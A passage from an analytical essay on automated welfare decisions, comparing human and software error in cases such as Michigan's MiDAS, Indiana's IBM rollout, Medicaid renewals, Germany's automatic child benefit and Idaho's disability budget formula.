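| | Awards wrong for any reason, per 100 | Overpaid through official error, % of spending | Underpaid through official error, % of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Pension | 7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Personal Independence Payment | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Universal Credit | 24 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
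| Pension Credit | 37 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Personal Independence Payment, which relies on human assessors to judge disability, has less official error than Universal Credit, which is calculated automatically. This doesn't show that people are more accurate than programs, because Universal Credit depends on rent, childcare, savings and household members, any of which can change within a month. Reviewers can also prove that a rent figure is wrong more easily than a judgment about how far someone can walk, so some errors in disability assessments may go uncounted.

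A low overall error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. The State Pension has the lowest overpayment rate of any DWP benefit, but one of its main errors affects people who spent years caring for others at home. A scheme that ran from 1978 to 2010 was supposed to protect their pensions, but some of those years are missing from their National Insurance records. The DWP and the tax office have had to identify people who might have lost money and invite them to apply for a correction.

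*DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, in Civil Service World, reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee want the Department for Work and Pensions to take official error as seriously as fraud, because reducing it is "largely within its own control". Separate figures for officers' and programs' errors would help, since retraining staff won't fix faulty code.

In American food assistance, public employees must decide who is eligible. The US Department of Agriculture, or USDA (2026), put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. States review about 50,000 case files a year for this estimate, and federal staff check roughly half of them again, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*. Overpayments and underpayments in Britain's Universal Credit add up to 8.9 per cent, which isn't far below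 the American figure. But about three-quarters of the British total is fraud by claimants, and it leaves out underpayments that claimants caused by their own mistakes.

The American error rate also leaves out some mistakes. According to *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, a personal data project by leppekja, the rate ignored errors below $57 in 2025 and doesn't count eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. A state could therefore lower its error rate by refusing doubtful cases, even if many of them qualified. APHSA (2026), the association of state welfare agencies, stresses that payment errors are not the same as fraud and reports that states are investing in automation, among other things, to reduce these errors.

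Direct audits of automated decisions are scarce. In the Swedish audit of outdated income figures, estimated underpayments made up about 0.4 per cent of decisions. The rate is low, but the audit covered only this kind of error, so it doesn't show how often Swedish programs get the law or the arithmetic wrong.

### Indiana's staged reform

The best causal evidence on automation in welfare offices concerns who stayed on benefits, not how accurate the payments were. In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced a plan to modernise the state's welfare system, which he said suffered from fraud, high error rates and very poor service. The state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to handle applications and renewals online and by phone. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) studies how the change affected food assistance (SNAP), cash assistance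 for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid.

The state introduced the system in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. Performance problems stopped the expansion after it had reached 59 of the 92 counties, with 48 per cent of the caseload. Wu and Meyer could therefore compare changes in the automated counties with changes in the others. For example, if the number of recipients grew by 20 per cent in the other counties but only 2 per cent in the automated ones, they would attribute a 15 per cent fall to the reform, because 102 is 15 per cent less than 120.

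The method assumes that enrolment in both groups of counties would have followed the same trend without automation. This might not have held, because a severe recession began during the rollout and the automated counties were poorer and more rural. But enrolment had moved in parallel for five years before the rollout, and unemployment followed similar paths afterwards. Wu and Meyer also found no significant effect on enrolment in Social Security pensions or Medicare, which IBM did not handle.

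A year after the reform, enrolment was 15 per cent lower in SNAP, 24 per cent lower in TANF and 4 per cent lower in Medicaid than it would have been without it. The difference between programmes seems to come mostly from how often people had to renew. TANF families in Indiana had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. TANF enrolment also fell the most and Medicaid the least among people who were receiving all three benefits before the reform, so differences between recipients can't explain much of the pattern.

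Part of the effect lasted after Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 per cent lower.

The people who dropped out at renewal were worse off than those who would normally have left. In SNAP, their earlier incomes were 7.9 per cent lower and their disability rates 5.1 per cent higher. At the application stage, by contrast, the people who failed to get in were less needy. Wu and Meyer suggest that a difficult process deters both people who hardly need the benefit, mostly new applicants, and people who can't cope with the paperwork, mostly those who have depended on a benefit for some time.

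The share of SNAP cases with an overpayment fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which suggests that the new process removed some ineligible people from the rolls. The state also lost some of its neediest recipients, but an official looking only at overpayments would have thought the reform was a success.

The state kept the final eligibility decisions, so the system in the study was not an automated welfare system as defined here, and the study did not test software against officers. IBM's system changed nearly everything before those decisions. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to call centres, and families lost the caseworker who had guided them through the forms. Callers reached a different operator each time, and sometimes no one answered. Recipients had to send in documents again because the new system needed electronic copies, and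 by early 2009 it had lost nearly 283,000 documents. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices didn't explain what the mistake was. One woman who was in hospital with terminal cancer missed a renewal interview and lost her Medicaid and food assistance, although she had called to explain.

The Indiana case is therefore strong evidence that people lose benefits when an agency removes personal help and tolerates fewer mistakes. It provides little evidence about the effect of having a person approve decisions. Officials still made the final decisions in Indiana, and this didn't prevent the losses.

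### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used its MiDAS system to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud and to impose penalties. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person check the results, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

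MiDAS is known for a 93 per cent error rate. That figure comes from a first review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings, of which the state overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed every fraud penalty that the person had not appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases the computer decided and cases it referred to an investigator.

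| | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This is a rare official comparison of results with and without human involvement, and the gap is large. But the agency didn't refer cases to investigators at random. If it sent them the cases with the most evidence, for example, more of those findings would have been upheld even if the investigators had added nothing. The 44 per cent reversal rate for cases with human involvement is also very high.

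One cause of the reversals was a bad method that both staff and software used. The agency had spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income, so people seemed to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefit. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals to this practice, in a partial count of cases that staff had handled. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also point to a major problem with importing data into MiDAS, which meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

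According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so the reversal rates don't mean that 85 or 93 per cent of the payments were correct. MiDAS was much worse at identifying intent than overpayments, as one would expect, because wage records don't show what a person was thinking. The difference mattered to claimants because a fraud finding brought large penalties on top of repayment.

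The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but compensating people took much longer. In 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state agreed to a further $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency had falsely accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023)).

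### Medicaid renewals for whole households

A 2023 fault in American Medicaid systems was more like the example of the grandparents. During the pandemic, states could not end people's coverage, and enrolment grew to 94 million. When the freeze ended in spring 2023, states had to check everyone's eligibility again. Federal rules required them to start with records they already held, such as wage data, and to renew people automatically if the records showed they still qualified.

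States were supposed to check each person's eligibility for renewal separately. According to PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people*, some programs instead flagged a whole household for more information and dropped every member if nobody replied. Suppose the monthly income limit is $1,500 for a parent and $2,500 for a child, and a mother of two earns $1,800. Her children still qualify, so the program should renew them without asking her for anything. A faulty program would send her a form because the household as a whole didn't clearly qualify, then end coverage for all three if she didn't return it.

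On 30 August 2023 the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, told every state to check for the fault. By 21 September, 30 states had reported it, and nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). The states had to pause the affected terminations unless they could ensure that the fault would not remove eligible people. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the fault had affected more than 100,000 people, according to Becker's *HHS*.

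Half a million people is only about 0.5 per cent of those enrolled. The rate was higher among people whose renewals had come up by then, but an overall accuracy figure might still have looked respectable while thousands of children were losing their health insurance. The case also shows that a consistent mistake can be easier to correct. Once CMS understood the mistake, the agency could describe it in one letter, and states could search for everyone who fitted the description. Restoring coverage doesn't undo all the harm, though, because a child may have missed treatment in the meantime.

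### New Zealand's suspended payments

New Zealand's failures in 2026 are harder to blame on either people or software. A law passed in 2025 requires the Ministry of Social Development to check at least once every 52 weeks that people on certain benefits still qualify and receive the right amount. When the bill was introduced, the Ministry of Social Development (2025) said automated decision-making would "administer aspects of these reviews". The checks began in March 2026, and payments soon stopped for people who should have kept them.

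The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) describes two failures. The legislation protected some payments from suspension but left out the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people with heating costs, so a review of another benefit could stop this one too. This affected 14,862 pensioners and veterans between 1 May and 7 August. The ministry had also underestimated the work involved. People returned their forms on time, but staff didn't process all of them before the deadline, and some main benefits stopped.

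News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that the prime minister and the social development minister both denied that the checks had led to wrongful cuts, but the ministry then confirmed that they had. The ministry could not say how many people had lost payments due to the backlog, because that information was in individual client files. This administrative failure had a common cause, but without central records the ministry couldn't list the victims as easily as the Medicaid agencies could. A review found payment errors of $2.5m, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*.

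The Public Service Association, the union for the ministry's staff, blames a rushed law and job cuts. It argues in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that if a law "processed by real people" can do this much damage, more automation with less oversight could do more. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but the ministry's review supports its point about the workload. Ricardo Menéndez March, a Green MP, instead blames an "algorithmic decision-making system" that sends out notices without enough people to handle the replies. Both accounts may be partly right, because most of the harm occurs when a deadline stops payments before staff have worked through the backlog of forms.

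A smaller incident in January was more clearly a software fault. RNZ's *Hundreds of pensions affected by IT error* (2026) reported that it affected about 200 pensioners, and that one man learned by phoning that the system had suspended everyone with a Canadian or Dutch pension. The pattern was obvious within days. By contrast, senior leaders did not learn of the full issue with winter payments until 13 August, although an employee had raised it on 30 April, according to Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days*. During those fifteen weeks, ministry staff who could see the mistake had no effective way to stop it.

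### Do fewer errors make approval unnecessary?

The claim that programs make fewer errors than officers, which is used to argue for removing human approval, is plausible for some tasks and false for others. A program given the right facts will almost never add up an award wrongly, while tired officers sometimes do. But MiDAS was very bad at identifying fraud. No official statistics show whether programs or officers make fewer errors overall. It would be more useful to compare a program alone with the same program plus a human approver, because few agencies are considering a return to calculating everything by hand.

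Fewer errors don't necessarily mean less harm. In the example, a program with a fifth of the officers' error rate could still cost claimants twice as much if it had a large fault that lasted two years. To judge the harm, an agency also needs to know who the errors affect, how much the people affected lose and for how long.

Supporters of automation can reply that program errors are easier to find and repair. The Medicaid case supports them, since a single federal letter led to action in 30 states within about three weeks. But Michigan's victims waited until 2024 for a remedy. Whether an authority looked for the pattern of errors and had the power to act on it mattered more than the software.

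The remaining assumption is that an approver would not improve the program's results enough to justify keeping her, and it is easier to defend than critics usually allow. Suppose the program makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 awards, and approvers correct 28 per cent of them, as in the earlier example of moderately careful officers. They fix 280 awards, but if they also wrongly change more than 280 of the 99,000 correct ones, about one in 350, the total number of errors goes up. If the program made 5,000 errors, they would fix 1,400, and the total would go up only if they wrongly changed more than about one correct award in 68. So the more accurate the program is, the more careful its approvers have to be to reduce the total number of errors.

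However, this calculation treats each correction separately. If approvers noticed that the 280 awards they had corrected all belonged to grandparents, the agency could correct the other 720 and repair the program. Approval would then help far more by revealing the fault than by correcting individual awards. But each approver might see only a few of these cases, so they would have to compare notes, and someone with authority would have to listen. A random sample of 1,000 awards would include about ten of the grandparents, so checking it could reveal the same fault with less work. An agency that drops approval because its program is accurate would need a check like this to find out when the program stops being accurate.

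## Speed, take-up and automatic awards

The error figures that governments publish mostly cover people who already receive a benefit. They leave out those who wait two months for a correct decision and those who qualify but never apply. Supporters of automation often have these groups in mind when they argue that delay and paperwork deprive people of money they are entitled to. They say automation reduces both, and that having an official approve every result would bring some of the delay back. If they are right, requiring human approval also harms people, who are harder to notice than the victims of a faulty program because they have no incorrect decision to point to.

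There is good evidence that delay and paperwork do harm, though the rest of the argument is less certain. Savin, Freitag and Borus, in *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, cite research showing that many Americans become homeless, go bankrupt or die while waiting for a final decision on disability benefits. Paperwork can also make people lose a benefit they already have, as it did in Indiana, where those who dropped out at renewal were poorer than those who normally left.

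### How much faster claims became

Automatic calculation helped the DWP handle nearly a million Universal Credit claims in a fortnight early in the pandemic. CPAG reports that the number of people on the benefit rose from 3 million in March 2020 to 6 million in April 2021. Officials probably could not have worked out that many monthly awards by hand.

The figures from before the pandemic are more mixed. ICAEW's *Universal Credit improves but attracts NAO criticism* (2020) reports that the share of new claimants paid on time rose from 55 to 90 per cent, but the number paid late also rose, from 113,000 in 2017 to 312,000 in 2019, because many more people were claiming. Everyone also had to wait at least five weeks for a first payment, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit: getting to first payment* (2020). The department uses that time to check the claim and assess a month's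 income and costs. Ministers chose to pay in arrears, so faster software would not shorten the wait.

In 2017 Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, became the first Swedish municipality to let a program decide applications for social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people with no other income. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) describes the process. A new applicant meets a caseworker. After that, people must reapply every month, and if they do so online, the program compares their income and expenses with the previous month's and with records from seven agencies. It decides the application if little has changed and passes it to a caseworker if a lot has.

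The program decided about a third of reapplications. A decision that might once have taken two days could now take less than a minute. Trelleborg itself reported, in an account published by OECD OPSI, an observatory for public sector innovation, that handling time fell from ten days to one. Both comparisons could be right if they start from different years, because the town had reorganised the process and moved applications online in 2015, two years before the program began making decisions.

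The town had also stopped asking most applicants to prove their income and expenses. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022), which draws on interviews with managers, politicians and caseworkers, reports that officials checked a random sample of about one in ten applications. Asking for less proof would have saved time even if a caseworker had still made every decision. From May 2019 the town again required some documents with new applications.

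The Swedish National Audit Office tried to separate the effect of automation from other changes in three national services: parental benefit, income tax and learner drivers' permits. It concluded that people got decisions faster and that administrative costs fell in all three services, but it could establish that automation caused the savings only for parental benefit. The agencies had not always checked whether automation had brought the improvements they hoped for.

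The average wait can also fall while some people wait much longer. Suppose 100 claimants each waited five days when officials handled their claims. A program now pays 95 of them immediately, and the other five wait 60 days while someone corrects their records. The average wait falls from five days to three, but those five wait twelve times as long as before.

### Whether approval causes the delay

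A program can speed up a process even if human approval wasn't what slowed it down. A claimant may wait because an employer hasn't sent a payslip, because the law sets a waiting period, or because her file is in a queue. Approval takes only minutes once an official opens the file, so it adds to the wait mainly when there are too few officials to handle the files.

The start of the pandemic was such a time. If officials had spent five minutes approving each of a million awards, the work would have taken about 83,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 1,100 people full-time for the fortnight. The department might have found that many people, but only by taking them off other work. The access argument is strong here because many claimants had just lost their income, and a wrong award would usually have done less harm than no award.

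In an ordinary month, an agency could keep a human check without making anyone wait by having an official review awards after payment. It could also hire more officials. The access argument is therefore mostly an argument against requiring approval *before* payment in an understaffed agency. Some supporters of automation would reply that agencies are always understaffed, which is true of many of them.

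### Paying people who haven't applied

Automation can also remove the need to apply. Since 2015, registering a birth in Austria has started the family allowance, and the tax office asks the parents for details only if something is missing. Estonia's social insurance agency finds new parents in the population register and offers them family benefits, which they accept online. Both systems work because a birth creates the right to the benefit, and the state records births anyway.

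Germany will start paying child benefit without an application in 2027. The benefit is €259 a month for each child, according to the Bundestag. After a birth, the Federal Central Tax Office gives the baby a tax number and notifies the Familienkasse, the agency that pays child benefit. Since 2024 the agency has then sent the parents a letter with a link to a partly completed form. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), lets the agency skip the form if it knows all the relevant facts, has no doubt that the family qualifies and has bank details for the payment. The agency will use a largely automatic process to decide whether to pay or send the letter.

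A form also lets parents choose who receives the money. When the agency works from a register instead, it has to choose for them. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026) explains how it will do this. A parent who already receives child benefit for an older child will get it for the new baby too. For a first child, the agency will pay whichever parent it has complete records for. If it has them for both, it will pay the mother, because parents choose her in nearly three-quarters of cases. The family can change the recipient of future payments without giving a reason.

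The Bundestag passed the law on 9 July 2026, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, approved it on 25 September (Hesse (2026), in *Bundesrat beschließt antragsloses Kindergeld ab 2027*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Familienkasse updates its software only in March, July and November. Automatic payments for second and later children are due to start in March. Payments for first children will follow in November at the earliest, because the agency needs a new connection to pension insurance records to check whether a parent works in Germany. If a parent works elsewhere in the EU, that country may have to pay first, and Germany may owe only part of the benefit or nothing.

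The agency can't pay a family automatically without their bank details. It had asked for permission to get these from the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and basic income support, but the government's bill left this out. Parliament put the permission back in the version it passed, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026).

### The effect on take-up

Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. The German reform will probably do little to raise it, because the government assumes that practically every birth already leads to an application. The reform should mainly save time. The government expects about 300,000 fewer applications a year, or 40 per cent of the total. At 40 minutes each, that would save families around 205,000 hours.

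The parents who would gain most from automatic payment may be the ones who still have to apply. At first the agency will pay automatically only if the child lives in Germany and at least one parent works there, so two unemployed parents will need to fill in the form, as will parents whose bank details the agency can't find. They will still get the letter and the partly completed form, so they will be no worse off than now. But the law gives nobody a right to an automatic award, and the first families to benefit will be those who have already managed to claim for an older child.

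Automatic awards can raise take-up more when many eligible people don't apply. One method is to use an award of one benefit as proof that a family qualifies for another. Social Security Scotland, which runs Scotland's own benefits, does this with two payments of the Best Start Grant, which help low-income families when a child is old enough for nursery and later for school. A program finds families already receiving Scottish Child Payment, a regular benefit for low-income parents. It then checks the other conditions and pays the grant unless the family has opted out.

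Suppose 1,000 families qualify for both benefits, 900 of them receive the regular payment, and only 600 used to apply for the grant. If those 600 are all among the 900, automatic awards could raise take-up of the grant from 60 to 90 per cent. The other 100 families would still get neither benefit unless they applied, and they may be the ones who find applying hardest.

To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare take-up before and after the change, preferably alongside take-up of a similar benefit that still required an application. Such figures aren't yet available for Germany. Bennett and colleagues cite research that found enrolling people from existing records moves the work from citizens to the state. A harder procedure cut enrolment in Indiana, so an easier one seems likely to raise it.

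### A program that can grant but not refuse

Social Security Scotland uses fully automated decisions only when the result is favourable to the claimant. For Scottish Child Payment, a program checks a parent's application against the conditions for an award. If the application meets them, the program makes the award with no official involved. Otherwise, it passes the application to a caseworker to assess.

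The Scottish agency follows a similar procedure when it takes over people's disability benefits from the DWP. The program checks the personal details and award information from the DWP against the agency's own records. If the details match and meet the criteria, the program makes the new award, and if they don't match, a caseworker takes over.

If a family doesn't receive Scottish Child Payment, the program that awards the Best Start Grant takes no further action and no caseworker looks at the case. The family has to apply, so a family that doesn't know about the grant will go without it. The agency can still correctly say that it automates only favourable decisions, because it hasn't refused these families anything.

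Using programs only for favourable decisions makes sense for practical reasons as well as for fairness. In Trelleborg, where the program could also refuse applications, a manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that "a positive decision is much easier to programme". To grant a benefit, a program only has to confirm that the claimant meets every condition. An agency can refuse a claim for many reasons and has to justify the one it gives. In 2018 the town was still developing the part of its program that handled refusals.

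### When a favourable result does harm

A favourable award can still be too low. Suppose a man is entitled to £110 a week for his disability, but his old award was wrongly set at £70. If a program finds matching records and carries the £70 over, it grants him a benefit but in effect refuses him £40 a week, and no official has any reason to open his file. An agency could avoid this by treating a result as favourable only if the claimant gets the highest rate, or everything he asked for. This works well for flat-rate grants, but it would send many more cases to officials for benefits with several rates or a means test.

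A wrong award can also turn into a debt. If the Familienkasse pays €259 a month for ten months to a family that has moved abroad and no longer qualifies, it may ask for €2,590 back. The parents might have been better off with a refusal, since they have probably spent the money. The German government gave this risk as its main reason for not dropping applications altogether, though its concern was that it could not always recover the money. Under the new law, the tax office must promptly notify the Familienkasse when a child or parent moves, which should keep such debts smaller. An agency could also bear the cost of its own mistakes by not reclaiming money from people who gave it correct information.

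People whose claims the program doesn't approve may have to wait longer than before, depending on staffing. Suppose ten officials each handle 100 claims a week, and a program takes over the easiest 700 of the 1,000. The remaining 300 take twice as long, so each official can handle only 50 a week, and the agency needs six officials. If it keeps all ten, people with difficult cases will get answers sooner than before. But a manager might cut the staff by 70 per cent to match the drop in claims. The three remaining officials would finish 150 claims a week, and the backlog would grow by 150 a week.

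A caseworker may also treat a referral as a sign that the claimant doesn't qualify. The mistake is natural, because referred claimants are less likely to qualify than claimants in general. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, and the program approves 700 of them and refers the other 300 applicants to a caseworker. Only 100 of those 300 are eligible. A caseworker who used to approve four claims in five will now approve one in three if she makes no errors, and she may come to expect a refusal. But the program might have referred a woman only because her surname differs between two databases. It would help to show the caseworker which condition the program couldn't confirm, and whether a record contradicted the claim or was missing.

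The main limit on favourable-only automation is that many benefits have to go down as well as up. Universal Credit changes every month with earnings, and if an official had to approve every reduction, the department would need a great many staff to check results that are nearly always right. The approach is therefore easiest to use for new claims and one-off grants.

### Work that moves to claimants

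Automation may move some work from the agency to the claimant, although the access argument assumes that it reduces paperwork. Bennett and colleagues interviewed Universal Credit recipients, some of whom had taught themselves how the calculation worked using Facebook groups and calculators from independent organisations. Correcting a wrong earnings figure took around two months. One woman's employer did not report her pay one month and reported double the next. She phoned the employer, the DWP and the tax office without success, received £100 in benefit, and had to apply for an emergency grant. When another woman queried her earnings figure, the DWP would not consider her payslips and told her to wait for the tax office to update its data.

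Not everyone found the new system harder. One man preferred it to tax credits, an older benefit for which he had to keep estimating his income. The researchers found many of their interviewees through food banks and community centres, so the sample probably includes more people in difficulty than a random one would. The interviews can therefore show what problems people have with the system, but can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

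Online systems can shut people out before a program calculates anything. In *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net*, an opinion piece about Connecticut, Scott (2026) points out that online access requires a working phone, an internet connection, language support, computer skills and time. Trelleborg's online form had instructions in Swedish, English and Arabic, but applicants had to complete it in Swedish. The town ran a help desk at the city hall for people who couldn't manage the form, and fewer people used it over time. Applicants may have learned to use the form, or some may have given up, but Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen did not interview any applicants.

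Some of the strongest evidence of exclusion comes from the United States. In 2025 the Social Security Administration made its largest ever staff cuts while pushing people towards its website and automated phone lines. Savin and colleagues interviewed 52 specialists who help people claim disability benefits, at organisations representing more than 8,000 claimants. The specialists said the changes were hardest on people with little internet access, unstable housing, or psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities. The agency cited shorter waits on its national phone line, but many specialists said they could not get an answer there or at a local office. Applications for disability benefits fell by 7 per cent in a year.

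Automation's share of the blame is hard to judge because the agency was losing thousands of staff at the same time. The specialists also relied on memory to compare 2025 with earlier years, so they may have remembered the past as better than it was. But people with no one to represent them probably had more trouble than those in the study. Their difficulties came mostly before the decision, when they tried to apply, ask a question or hand in a document. Keeping staff to answer the phone might have helped them, but having an official approve the final amount would not have.

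### What happened to the saved time

Agencies often promise that automation will let staff spend more time on people with complicated problems. In Trelleborg this seems partly true. Caseworkers told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that they had more time for appeals and difficult applications, and many moved from deciding claims to helping people find work. However, the number of caseworkers handling benefits fell from 11 to 3, according to the Eticas Foundation, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of algorithms.

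The program can't account for the whole fall from 11 caseworkers to 3. It fully decided about 30 per cent of online applications, so if every application took the same amount of work, the town would still have needed seven or eight caseworkers. The program also did part of the work on many other applications, and the town had asked for fewer documents and moved some tasks to job advisers. The fall may therefore include transfers as well as lost jobs.

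Schlyter (2018), a Trelleborg official, reported that the town's spending on the benefit also fell, from 39.2 million kronor in 2016 to 34.9 million in 2017, while the number of people leaving assistance for work or study rose from 369 to 450. Spending can fall because people need less help or because eligible people stop applying, and these figures don't distinguish between the two. They also don't separate the effect of the program from that of the extra help with finding work. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes research in this field as limited, and the university's project is studying whether such software affects approval rates.

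When Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, began to adopt Trelleborg's model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers resigned, though a few later returned. They objected to the reorganisation as well as the software, and feared that a focus on getting parents into work would make staff overlook concerns such as a child's welfare. In Germany, the Familienkasse supports automation partly because it expects a shortage of skilled workers. The German government expects the administration's yearly costs to rise by about €147,000, so the gain goes to parents rather than to the administration.

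Some of the saving in Sweden's national agencies may have come from cutting work that should have continued. The auditors warned that agencies might too often have given low priority to manual checks, including checks on cases with a high risk of error or fraud. Cutting these checks makes an agency look more efficient if the mistakes they would have caught aren't counted.

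## Reasons, appeals and the claim to a human decision

A claimant who objects to an automated award may want to know why the agency set that amount, to have a mistake corrected, or to have a person decide her case. An agency can provide any one of these without the others, though critics of automation often ask for all three together.

A claimant can get an explanation, a correction or a human decision without getting the other two. Suppose a woman's monthly benefit falls from £600 to £450 because her employer reported the wrong pay. If the agency sends her the full calculation but won't let her dispute the payroll figure, she knows why her benefit fell but can't do anything about it. If the program receives the employer's amended report a week later and automatically pays her the missing £150, it has corrected the mistake, but she has had no explanation and no contact with an official. If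 an officer calculates the £450 by hand, refuses to discuss it and allows no appeal, a person has decided her case, but she has neither a reason nor the money.

Human approval guarantees only that a person takes part in the decision. An official who approves the £450 might not explain it or notice the mistake.

### Citron's "Technological Due Process"

"Technological Due Process" (2008), by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron, sets out the best-known legal argument about reasons for automated decisions. In American law, an agency must usually publish a new rule and invite comments on it. When it applies a rule to someone, it must tell that person and give them a chance to be heard. Citron argued that an automated system can both make and apply rules while escaping both sets of safeguards. A programmer who misstates a rule in effect makes a new one that nobody published, and the program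 then applies it to people whose notices don't mention it.

Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the code between 2004 and 2007. She proposed that such systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, which the agency could use to write its notices. She also wanted agencies to publish and test their code, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result.

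American courts decide what procedures a person is owed by weighing her interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. Citron answered the objection about cost by arguing that a hearing that exposes a fault in a program is worth spending more on, because it can help everyone the fault affects, while a hearing about an officer's mistake usually helps one person.

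An audit trail is fairly easy to keep for a rules-based program because the program already works through every step. In Colorado, an audit trail alone would not have been enough. It would have shown claimants which rule the program had applied, but they would still have needed someone to compare that rule with the law.

### Idaho's disability budgets

In 2011 and 2012, Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, began getting calls from people whose Medicaid support the state had cut. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, reports that they had no idea why. The callers were adults with developmental disabilities who relied on the programme for help to live at home, or their families. Their lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew to cover more than 4,000 people.

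The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how Idaho set people's budgets. An assessor visited each person, spoke to a relative or guardian, and filled in a form of about six pages on matters such as eating, mobility and living situation. She then typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted dollars for each answer. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94. It then adjusted the total for other answers and automatically put the final figure into a notice, without anyone approving it. An official later reviewed her plan for spending the money, but the plan had to fit within that budget.

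Claimants received copies of the assessment and the calculation with the notice, but could not see from them why this year's figure was lower than last year's. In an earlier ruling, quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, Judge Lynn Winmill wrote that people learned from the notice only that "several factors may have affected" their budgets. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that such a notice was inadequate, because people need enough detail to prepare a response.

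By 2016 the state was on its third proposed notice, and Winmill rejected that one too. The notice let an assessor tick a box to say that she had "verified" a change. If a care worker told her that a man had learned to dress himself, she could record the change and tick the box without mentioning the care worker, and the man wouldn't know whose account to dispute. Winmill wanted the assessor to state what she had relied on.

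The state had also refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In a settlement, it agreed to let claimants inspect and copy the formula and the data behind it. Access to a copyrighted test booklet, whose scores were used to calculate the budget, was still restricted. Claimants could look at parts of it but couldn't copy them or use them at a hearing. The publisher feared lost sales and coached answers if the booklet were disclosed. Winmill thought the risk of uncorrected mistakes mattered more, since a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

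Once the claimants' lawyers could examine the formula, they found problems more serious than those with the notices. The state had started with 3,512 people's records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that it built the tool from 733. State staff estimated that the tool would give 10 to 15 per cent of people too little, but they had never checked how many people actually received too little. A manager testified that the state had stopped planned tests on legal advice because of the lawsuit. Officials used to reconsider budgets by hand when people asked, and raised 62 per cent of those they reconsidered, but the state then abolished this step. The 62 per cent is probably not the error rate for all budgets, because people with low budgets had more reason to ask.

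Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, letting claimants use the booklet in appeals, defining the standard for a higher budget, and giving everyone a competent person to help them appeal. He did not require an official to approve each budget, so the order left that decision to the software.

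It has been hard to enforce. In a 2016 settlement, the state agreed to develop a new system. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who supervises compliance, to speed up the process. In late 2025 the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants, still listed no fair replacement.

### What counts as an explanation

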